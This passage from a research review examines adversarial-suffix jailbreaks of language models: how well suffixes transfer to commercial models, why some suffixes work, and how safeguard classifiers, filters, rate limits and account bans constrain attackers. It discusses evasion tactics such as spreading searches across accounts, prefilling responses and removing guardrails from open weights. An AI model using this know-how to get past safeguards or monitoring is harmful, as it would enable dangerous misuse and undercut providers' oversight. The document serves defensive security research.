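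### The first results on commercial models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found suffixes using white-box access to Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight chat models. They added the suffixes to 388 harmful requests and sent the combined prompts to five commercial models. They counted a reply as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request.

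| Model | No suffix | Best single suffix from Vicuna alone | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

In the last column, the attacker gets several chances at each request. For PaLM 2, the model then behind Google's chatbot Bard, the researchers also checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The 66% for PaLM 2 therefore allows up to 32 replies per request, while the 46.9% for GPT-4 allows four. Elsewhere in the paper, Zou and colleagues report 53.6% for GPT-4 without explaining the difference.

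GPT-4 also complied more readily than the other models. It complied with 8% of the requests without any attack and with 13% when the researchers added a short readable instruction. The best Vicuna suffix raised its compliance rate by about 26 percentage points over no attack, which is still a large effect for a suffix that nobody had tuned on GPT-4.

A provider would have had trouble noticing these attacks by counting queries, since four attempts per request are far fewer than a search would need. An attacker could also get better results than the suffixes alone by rewording requests by hand. One of the researchers reworded the requests that had still failed on GPT-3.5, spending no more than 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work. Part of an attacker's success with transferred suffixes may thus come from ordinary human persuasion.

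### Whether similar training explains the differences

Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked better on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. A model trained on another model's replies might share some of its weaknesses, and a suffix that exploits one of them would work on both.

The 2023 figures fit this explanation only partly. It could account for the gap between GPT-4 and Claude, but the best Vicuna suffix did almost as well on PaLM 2, which came from Google, as on GPT-4. The eight replies per prompt may have inflated the PaLM 2 figure. On Claude Instant 1, a suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco together succeeded on 37.6% of requests, compared with 2.6% for the best suffix from Vicuna alone. The choice of source models therefore mattered for reasons the ChatGPT connection doesn't explain. Claude 2 may have had better refusal training, or filters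 that outsiders couldn't see.

Zou and colleagues also saw cases in which a suffix kept improving on the models it was found on while its success on other models declined, a sign that it had become too closely fitted to the source models. A suffix can apparently exploit quirks of one model as well as weaknesses that many models share, and the search on the source model doesn't distinguish between them.

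### Failures to transfer between open-weight models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the 2023 search on the same source models and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open-weight models. They measured how much adding a suffix increased the share of harmful answers. The suffixes had some effect on a few models, such as MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero.

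Those three models were all trained on preferences between answers. Most of the more vulnerable ones had learned to refuse by imitating examples, which taught them to turn down plain harmful requests but gave them little resistance to suffixes. Meade and colleagues built one such model by training the base version of Llama 2 7B on replies from the chat version. It answered about as few plain harmful requests as the chat version (only 0.2%), but a white-box search broke it much faster.

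This result also suggests a limit to the ChatGPT explanation. If an imitator can copy a model's refusals without copying its resistance, the imitator probably has weaknesses of its own, and suffixes that exploit those weaknesses will fail on the original model. Vicuna was the imitator in the 2023 tests, so shared training data would have helped only suffixes that happened to exploit a weakness Vicuna shared with ChatGPT.

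Suffixes did not reliably transfer between closely related models either. Those found on Llama 2 7B did not work on Llama 2 13B, or vice versa. This is limited evidence against transfer, because the search often failed on the source model too. Three suffixes made for Llama 2 13B raised its own rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points, even though each search could run for up to 24 hours. The failures of the Vicuna suffixes are stronger evidence, because those suffixes did work on Vicuna.

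Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result because OpenAI could have patched the models without telling anyone. They also say that suffixes which transfer to preference-trained models may exist, and that their experiments show only how hard it is to find them reliably with the 2023 method.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, another paper from 2024, claims nearly the opposite, that a suffix from the same search is "inherently universal and transferable", even when made with one model and one request. The two papers can be reconciled if most suffixes transfer badly and a few transfer well. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes per set of source models and could easily have missed the few that transfer well. Researchers needed many more suffixes to see how much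 they vary.

### What suffixes that transfer have in common

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B), with 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Most of the study concerns transfer between requests on one model, with a smaller test of transfer between models. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human raters 98.65% of the time.

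The analysis relies on the refusal direction. When a model has read a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average state for harmful ones gives a direction, v, and a model whose state points strongly along v tends to refuse. Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix moves the state back along this direction:

push = a · v − a′ · v

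Here a is the state after the request alone, a′ is the state after the request with the suffix, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose a state had only two numbers and v were (1, 0). If a suffix moved the state from (5, 2) to (1, 5), the push would be 4. The state would also have moved 3 units sideways, in a direction unrelated to refusal.

Push was the best predictor of success overall. When Ball and colleagues examined it alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that a suffix worked on a new request by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2, with the other two models in between. Sideways movement was also associated with success on its own, but its effect was small and inconsistent once they accounted for push. Requests that initially pointed more strongly toward refusal were harder to jailbreak on three of the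 four models. The new request's similarity to the one the suffix was made for made little difference.

These findings explain how a suffix works better than they explain why it transfers. If the refusal direction governs refusal, a suffix that cancels that direction will produce compliance. Push doesn't explain why a suffix found on one model should also cancel refusal in another, because researchers have to measure it inside the target model, which an attacker can't do if the model is API-only. The practical gain was also modest. When Ball and colleagues used their findings to look for better suffixes on Llama 3.2, the average success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1%.

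Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which resisted attacks better than Qwen, worked more often on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. This was the only pair of models they compared. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in another pair. With the 2023 search, suffixes from Llama 2 7B worked on about 50% of requests on Yi 1.5 9B, while suffixes from Yi worked on 6.5% on Llama 2. The paper marks the error margins for the Yi suffixes as placeholders, so those figures deserve some caution.

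Both asymmetries could arise because Qwen and Yi are easy to fool with suffixes from any source. A fairer test compares suffixes from different sources on the same targets. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Snare*, using suffixes from three open-weight models. Suffixes from Llama 3 8B, the hardest of the three to attack directly, transferred best, with average success rates of 21% on four other open-weight models and 15% on three API-only ones. But in Xiao and colleagues' tests with the 2023 search, suffixes from Llama 2 and Yi did about equally well on API-only models. A well-defended source may help, but the evidence is thin. An attacker would still face a harder task if the target were better defended than any downloadable model.

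### How much retraining disrupts a suffix

Du and colleagues also tested whether a suffix still works after changes to the model it was found on. They retrained three open-weight models by adding a small set of new parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size or less. Suffixes that had often worked on the original models had a measured success rate of zero on the retrained versions.

Old suffixes may still work after other small updates, because Du and colleagues designed this retraining as a defense specifically to disrupt suffix searches. Their success rate also excludes jailbreaks that the defense could trace by spotting certain rare tokens in the prompt, so a rate of zero does not mean that the model always refused. When they aimed the same kind of attack directly at the retrained models, about 30% of attempts produced harmful answers, but the reported success rate was still zero because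 the defense traced all of those attempts.

There is still weak evidence that the weakness a suffix exploits can depend on fine details of a model's weights. That would be consistent with the failures between Llama 2 7B and 13B. Du and colleagues similarly found that suffixes from Qwen 2.5 7B worked on only 3% of requests on Qwen 2 14B, another model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Finding out how long suffixes last in practice would require testing the same ones on successive ordinary releases of a model.

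### Transfer to API-only models in 2026

Three 2026 papers, by Du and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Rajput and Subramanyam, measured transfer to API-only models. *SALSA*, by Rajput and Subramanyam, tested suffixes derived from attacks on three small open-weight models.

| Study | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Newer models | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 2–14% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1–22%; GPT-4.1 mini: 3–11% | GPT-4o gave the reply its highest rating for harm |
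| Xiao and colleagues | 43–84% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 42–69% | A classifier trained to recognize harmful answers accepted the reply |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | 99% | GPT-4o: 45% | A safeguard model judged at least one reply harmful in 100 attempts |

Success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo range from 2% to 99%, although the model is old and all three teams used suffixes from small open-weight models. Xiao and colleagues tested a published transfer attack that succeeded on more than 60% of requests. Du and colleagues seem to have used the same attack, but it succeeded on at most 14% of theirs. The two teams used different source models, requests and judges, so their papers don't show which difference mattered most.

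One likely reason is that Xiao and colleagues sent a fixed handwritten instruction with every suffix. They did not report how often the instruction worked without a suffix. Handwritten text can be very effective by itself. Andriushchenko and colleagues' prompt succeeded on every request on GPT-3.5 Turbo before they added any suffix. Until someone tests Xiao and colleagues' instruction alone, the 42–69% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is evidence that the instruction and suffix worked in combination, but we don't know how much the suffix contributed.

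The same tests show that an open-weight model can resist suffixes found on other models better than an API-only model can. Gemma 7B, an open-weight model that Google released in early 2024, gave harmful answers to between 3% and 27% of the requests. Google's API-only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so far more often, so keeping its weights private did not protect it from these suffixes.

Rajput and Subramanyam's success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. On Llama 2 13B, their method succeeded on 96% of requests with 100 suffixes and on 5% with one. They do not give a single-suffix rate for GPT-4o. If all requests were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the 45% success rate with 100 suffixes would imply about 0.6% per suffix. The average would be higher if some requests were much easier than others. By the same 100-attempt measure, an earlier method succeeded on 1%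 or 22% of requests, depending on which open-weight models were used to find its suffixes.

Repetition alone might account for some of the 45%. Chouldechova and colleagues had shown how much it can achieve on Llama 2 7B, and trying a hundred different suffixes also means making a hundred attempts. GPT-4o would probably refuse more consistently than Llama 2 7B, but only a test that repeated the same requests without suffixes, scored by the same judge, could separate the effect of the suffixes from the effect of repetition.

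An attacker could afford to try any of these methods. Xiao and colleagues' searches took about three to eight hours on a single consumer graphics card, and Rajput and Subramanyam could produce 100 candidates in a fraction of a second once their system was ready. The hundred attempts per request on the target model are more likely to give the attacker away.

None of the three papers tested a Claude model, GPT-5 or anything in the GPT-6 family. The newest API-only model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is a small, inexpensive model from 2025. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often suffixes transfer to the most capable models now available to customers.

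### Compliance and exact output

All of these rates measure general compliance, which counts any harmful answer to the request. An exact string is harder to force because the suffix has to control every token. The strings in Zou and colleagues' test averaged 16 tokens. If each correct token had a 90% chance, the model would complete a 16-token string less than one time in five. At 50% per token, it would do so about once in 65,000 attempts.

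With white-box access, Zou and colleagues made Vicuna 7B produce exact target strings in 88% of attempts and Llama 2 7B in 57%. They did not test whether transferred suffixes could do the same on commercial models, and in Hayase and colleagues' comparison, transferred suffixes never produced the target string. An attacker who needs exact output, for example to make other software run a particular command, would probably have to adapt the attack to the target model. Someone who only wants help with a harmful task doesn't need exact output, so these failures are weak evidence against transfer for ordinary jailbreaks.

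### How dependable transfer is

An attacker can't count on a particular suffix working on a particular API-only model. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tried their GPT-4 suffix on Claude models, the results differed completely from one model to another. An attacker with many suffixes is more likely to succeed, and on GPT-4o, about a hundred were enough to succeed on nearly half of the requests. Interface restrictions are still useful because transfer is unreliable, but suffixes have transferred often enough that a provider can't rely on those restrictions alone.

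The missing measurement is how often a suffix that works on the open-weight model it came from also works on a current API-only model. Researchers would start with several hundred new suffixes from a range of open-weight models, because a provider may have trained its model against published ones, and discard any that failed on their source model. They would send each remaining suffix once with each request and report each suffix's success rate separately, because an average could hide a few very effective ones.

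Researchers would also need to send the same requests with no suffix, with random tokens of the same length, and with any handwritten instruction but no suffix. Only improvement over the best of these results should be attributed to the suffix. A filter can block a suffix that would have worked on the main model, so the provider would have to allow a second round of tests with its safeguard classifiers switched off. Repeating the test after each new release would show how long a suffix keeps working.

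If one suffix in 20 worked on a typical request, an attacker would need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and hiding logprobs would add little protection. If only one in 10,000 worked, the attacker would need about 30,000 attempts, the same number of queries Jawad and colleagues allowed for a complete text-only search.

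## What filters, monitoring and account bans add

An attacker can find a suffix on a downloaded model without anyone noticing, but must send it to the provider to use it on the provider's model. An attacker who searches directly on an API-only model sends every query through the provider's servers. The provider can block requests, compare them with earlier ones and close the accounts that send them, regardless of what the API returns.

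### Which part of a search each defense obstructs

| Defense | What the provider does | What becomes harder for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard classifier | Blocks requests or answers that a separate model judges harmful | Finding a suffix that gets past two or more models at once |
| Filter for improbable text | Blocks prompts that contain very unlikely token sequences | Using gibberish, which most candidates are |
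| Detection of near-identical queries | Flags long runs of similar prompts | Testing many small changes to one prompt |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of requests per minute or day | Finishing a long search quickly |
| Identity check | Ties each account to a real person or company | Replacing a closed account |
| Account ban | Ends access after repeated violations | Continuing after many failures |
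| Batch-level monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns across many requests | Hiding a search whose separate requests look harmless |

Filters for improbable text usually measure perplexity. A language model gives each token of the prompt a probability based on the text before it, and

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Suppose a request of 80 tokens has a perplexity of 20, and the attacker adds a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 69, so a filter that looks at the average might let it through. A filter that measures each stretch of 20 tokens separately would catch the suffix easily.

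Such a filter may also block passwords, serial numbers and unusual computer code. Readable suffixes like those of Basani and Zhang can still get past it.

Rate limits mainly affect long searches. If a provider allowed each account 1,000 requests a day, an attacker with one account would need a month to make 30,000 queries, the most that Jawad and colleagues allowed per harmful request. The 660,000 queries in UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers would take nearly two years. But the text-only search from October 2025 averaged fewer than 100 queries on every model, so an attacker could finish it in a day.

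Bans and identity checks work best together. Suppose a search takes 660,000 queries, the provider's classifier blocks half of them, and the provider closes an account after 100 blocked requests. The attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. At $1 each, they would cost $3,300, ten times what UK AISI paid for its queries. If an identity check raised the price of a new account to $50, the total would be $165,000.

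### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its safeguard classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model then generated examples of both kinds, and the researchers used these to train one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. The second classifier estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and can stop it partway through.

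According to Sharma and colleagues, the output classifier mitigates suffix attacks of the kind introduced in 2023. An attacker tunes a suffix to change the main model's behavior, but the output classifier checks the answer, which must contain harmful material to be useful to the attacker. The attacker could try to make the model disguise its answer, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block requests for disguised answers.

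They first tested a prototype in a two-month bounty program. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

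The 3,700 hours of testing that UK AISI mentions come from a public demonstration in February 2025, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Over a week, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got answers to all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak.

The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic says that in a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and fix the weaknesses those users find. But the successful strategies Anthropic lists were the kind people devise by hand. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about automated searches, and UK AISI's later attack showed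 that such a search could succeed.

A more practical version reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, an increase that was not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 3.5% of the older system's computing overhead. The original output classifier checked answers without the requests, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless out of context. The new system checks both together. It first applies a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal values, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. When the researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, it sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier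 and flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. None found a universal jailbreak, which here meant one that got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. After 30 hours, one tester found an attack that worked on more than five of the questions.

The evidence that the new system is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Testers had found 13 attacks of that severity on the older system in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Some of the tests also used different questions and rewards. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

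These classifiers also cover only certain subjects. The tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5 has separate classifiers for cybersecurity, and Anthropic has listed which harms those classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. For a harmful request outside the covered subjects, a suffix may have to overcome only the main model's refusals.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

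In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared the safeguards of four API-only models. The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, or "attacker goals", with 72 each on chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half asked for specific technical information, and the rest were simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose.

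The researchers combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced tester put together another 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in at least one domain. To save money, they first tried each attack on a few goals, then tested only the promising attacks on all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
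|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at more than $14,000 |

The costs cover API charges for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, but not the attacker's labor or replacing closed accounts. FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain on Grok 4.5, but this conflicts with the full results. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random attacks included no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

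The same announcement gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. Timm and colleagues also made a more cautious estimate that accounted for many successful attacks being near-duplicates. By that estimate, one universal jailbreak outside biology would cost $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. In biology, the estimate was more than $14,200 for all four models, so the large differences between companies did not appear in every domain.

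The researchers estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend at least $14,000 to break one of the stronger models, but nobody spent that much and succeeded. They based the estimate on a statistical limit. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks would work. The real cost could be much higher, or the attacker might never succeed with these techniques. Someone with a better method might pay less.

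Errors by the automated judges are unlikely to explain the difference between the models. In a sample that human reviewers checked, the judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. The reviewers found no real jailbreaks among the 200 replies in the sample that came from earlier Claude and GPT models. But an attack that worked on 60% of the goals in a domain would not count as universal, so a model with a score of zero may still have given some harmful answers.

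Customers reach all four models through an interface, yet jailbreaking the two strongest models cost more than a hundred times as much as jailbreaking Grok 4.5. Interface access alone therefore doesn't explain why some models resist attack. Differences in the token probabilities that the interfaces return can't explain it either, because the researchers didn't adapt their attacks to the responses. They credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, though refusal training may also have contributed.

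The results also give little direct evidence about suffixes. Timm and colleagues left out every method that searches against the target, including the 2023 suffix search and UK AISI's attack, because running such searches for so many goals would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The gap between the models might therefore be smaller, or their ranking different, if attackers used suffixes found by search.

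Gray Swan, a security company, covers newer models with a different test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how likely a model's safeguards are to fail within one jailbreak attempt. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the likelihood is 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% for chemical weapons. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about 12 attempts for a 50% chance of success on Gemini 4 Neon and about 49 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The extra attempts give the provider more time to notice the attacker.

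### Recognizing a search from its queries

A suffix search produces a long series of nearly identical prompts. A provider can detect this by storing a compact fingerprint of each query and comparing it with earlier ones. Researchers call this stateful detection and have developed it mainly for image classifiers.

Honest customers also send similar queries. Consecutive frames from a surveillance camera, for example, can look like an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tried to reduce these false alarms on image classifiers with a second check. Their system first picks out similar queries, then looks at how the classifier's scores change from one to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier results, which leaves a pattern in the scores that ordinary camera frames should not show.

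The system detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%. The older detectors in the comparison reached 97%, with false alarm rates of up to 42%.

Even a 6% false positive rate would be high for a large service. Suppose the rate applied to customers, and 100 out of a million customers were running a search. The provider would flag the 100 attackers along with about 60,000 innocent customers. It could use the flags to choose accounts for closer inspection, but it couldn't reasonably close accounts on that evidence alone.

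The rates could be better or worse for language models. Developers often send the same long instructions thousands of times and change only a line or two, so their prompts resemble one another much as the camera frames do. But a provider can check whether the repeated part is a harmful request, and if it is, an innocent explanation is less likely. The provider can also use the token probabilities that it hides from customers.

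Attackers can try to make their queries look different from one another. Lee and colleagues got past Blacklight, an older detector, by exploiting the shortcuts it used to compare images quickly. Their own system randomizes part of the comparison and keeps the random choices secret. If those choices leak, a provider can replace them, which meets one of the conditions Carlini and colleagues set for relying on a secret.

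UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop attacks like its own, which rely on a general search method rather than a single flaw that a company can patch. It therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, such as closing an account after repeated flags. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed specific countermeasures to UK AISI's attack.

Counting flags can be effective because a good classifier rarely flags honest customers. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a customer who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would get half a flag on average. If flags were independent, the chance of that customer getting ten or more flags would be less than one in a billion, while a suffix search might produce ten within a minute.

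In practice, flags are not independent. A toxicologist might trigger the classifier every day, and a company that runs a chatbot may send requests from thousands of people through one account. A provider therefore has to check what the flagged requests have in common before it closes an account. For example, an honest toxicologist is unlikely to send the same forbidden question 500 times with a different string of gibberish at the end each time.

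### Attackers who use many accounts or search elsewhere

An attacker can divide a search among many accounts so that none sends a suspicious number of requests. Lee and colleagues point out that this defeats detectors that compare queries only within one account. Blacklight compares each query with earlier ones from all customers, so using extra accounts doesn't hide the similarity between queries. Comparing queries across accounts takes more storage and computing, and a provider that has promised to delete customers' prompts quickly may not be able to keep a long record.

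If the attacker relies on transfer instead, the provider sees far fewer queries. A ban helps less the better the suffixes transfer. If one in 20 works, an attacker has a 64% chance of success within 20 attempts, so a ban after 20 blocked requests will often come too late. If only one in 10,000 works, the chance is 0.2%, and the ban will nearly always come in time.

A safeguard classifier makes it harder to prepare an attack outside the provider's system. An attacker can practice on an open-weight model, but can't download the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use. A suffix that makes the main model comply may still fail because the classifier detects the harmful request or the harmful answer. To tune the suffix against the classifier, the attacker has to send queries that the provider can see.

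Bans are least effective against someone who already has a working suffix, because that person keeps the harmful answer after the account is closed. The provider can still learn from the attack, for example by training its classifier on the suffix to block later attempts to use it.

### What data from live services would settle

Outsiders can test a classifier by trying to get past it, but they can't easily tell how well a provider monitors its accounts. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had strengthened its protections against repeated misuse. After a researcher reported jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and, according to SecurityWeek, found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. This is somewhat reassuring, but a jailbreak that fooled the classifiers might also escape a review that relied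 on similar tools.

The most useful figure would be the number of queries an attacker can make from an ordinary account before the provider intervenes. UK AISI could not measure this in its attack because the companies had exempted its accounts from bans. A provider could let outside testers run known searches from ordinary accounts without warning the staff who enforce its rules. It could then report how many queries each search made before the account was closed, and how many searches went unnoticed.

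If providers usually closed accounts after 200 suspicious requests, an attacker with one account could not complete a search that takes thousands of queries, but could often complete the October 2025 search if it worked on current models. The testers could then measure how much extra accounts help by dividing each search among ten or a hundred accounts.

Providers would also need to report how many honest customers they suspended, since a company could stop nearly every suffix search by closing accounts at the first flag. Publishing the exact thresholds would help attackers stay below them, so a provider could give the full results to a government tester and publish only whether detection typically takes tens, hundreds or thousands of queries.

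## How the threat differs between open-weight and API-only models

A query limit protects a model only if the attacker has to send queries to someone else. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't have to, but one who rents access to it from a hosting company does. Hosted open-weight models therefore fall between privately run open-weight models and API-only models.

| | Open-weight model on the attacker's own machine | Open-weight model run by a host | API-only model |
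|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | Every score and gradient | What the host returns, and the rest after downloading the weights | What the provider returns |
| Attempts nobody else observes | All of them | Any made on a downloaded copy | Only those made on other models |
| Removing safeguards | The attacker can retrain the model and leave out any filter | The host's filters stay, but the attacker can change hosts | The attacker needs a fine-tuning service with weak checks |
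| Fixing a flaw after release | The attacker can keep the old version | The host can update its own copy | The provider can update the model for everyone |

The largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026, has nearly three trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a consumer graphics card holds. Most attackers would have to rent the hardware, but a company that rents out whole machines has much less opportunity to read prompts than one that sells access to a model.

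### Changing the model instead of searching for a suffix

An adversarial suffix gets a model to comply without changing it. Someone who holds the weights can instead modify the model so that it no longer refuses, and then make every harmful request in plain words. *Illusory Safety* (2025), a report by FAR.AI, describes removing the guardrails of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, while preserving the quality of its answers. A nonsense suffix may preserve quality less well, since Chouldechova and colleagues warn that it can produce garbled or invented answers.

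The change also needs to be made only once, because a skilled person can publish the altered weights for people without that skill to download. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, discusses terrorist misuse of such "abliterated" models.

Some open-weight models have such weak safeguards that an attacker doesn't need to remove them. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations, and that its safeguards blocked neither.

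Suffixes still matter when someone other than the attacker is running the open-weight model. Suppose a company builds a customer service assistant on one. An attacker can't alter the company's copy, but can download the same weights, search for a suffix in private and try it on the assistant. The attacker doesn't have to rely on the suffix transferring to an unfamiliar model. The suffix may still fail, because the company's system prompt, filters or fine-tuning can change how the assistant responds.

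Customers can also retrain some API-only models. *Illusory Safety* reports that the guardrails of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were easy to remove in February 2025 because their providers let customers fine-tune them. This weakness is easier to correct than the release of weights, because a provider can inspect the training examples, test the resulting model and withdraw the fine-tuning service.

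### How easily attackers get past the safeguards

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports FAR.AI's test of the new Kimi model. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% of requests under attack. The attack prefilled the model's response with the same short text each time, and it worked in every area the researchers tested, including chemical, biological and cyber threats.

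It is unclear whether FAR.AI ran the weights or used a hosted service. Moonshot had opened its own API on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, so both could have been available. A host can stop offering prefilling, but that would do little to stop an attacker who can run the weights.

In an earlier FAR.AI study, *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, and sent all their requests through DeepSeek's official API. The model refused every direct request, but three kinds of attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area. The slowest took about 150 minutes of a person's time. The fastest took about 15 because it reused a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

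DeepSeek could have blocked that jailbreak on its own servers, so open weights alone do not explain the result. The developer of an open-weight model may have less reason to pay for filters on its API, since attackers can go around them. But some API-only models are weakly protected too. FAR.AI estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, an API-only model, at $58. Any comparison between open-weight and API-only models therefore partly measures how much each developer invested in safeguards.

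The same problem affects a figure in FAR.AI's summary of *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by Xander Davies of UK AISI. The summary describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but Davies gives no such figure in the transcript. He says that safeguards have improved much less where attackers can manipulate the weights directly. Throughout the talk, he measures safeguards by how long his team took to attack a model, which he calls "a pretty rough metric". The factor of 15 is therefore probably a ratio of attack times, but neither the summary nor the transcript identifies the models or requests it is based on.

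A factor of 15 is also not unusual among the differences Davies reports. On one model, his team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, a factor of 30. The latest models from different providers took between 30 minutes and five hours. Of two models released six months apart, one took ten minutes and the other more than seven hours. A provider's effort in a particular area can evidently change the time needed by more than a factor of 15.

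The time needed to find a jailbreak also doesn't reflect several advantages of having the weights. An attacker who spends 20 minutes jailbreaking a downloaded model can use the result indefinitely, whereas after five hours of work on an API-only model, the provider may close the attacker's account the same day or block the jailbreak by the next.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

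A provider can also withdraw an API-only model entirely. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

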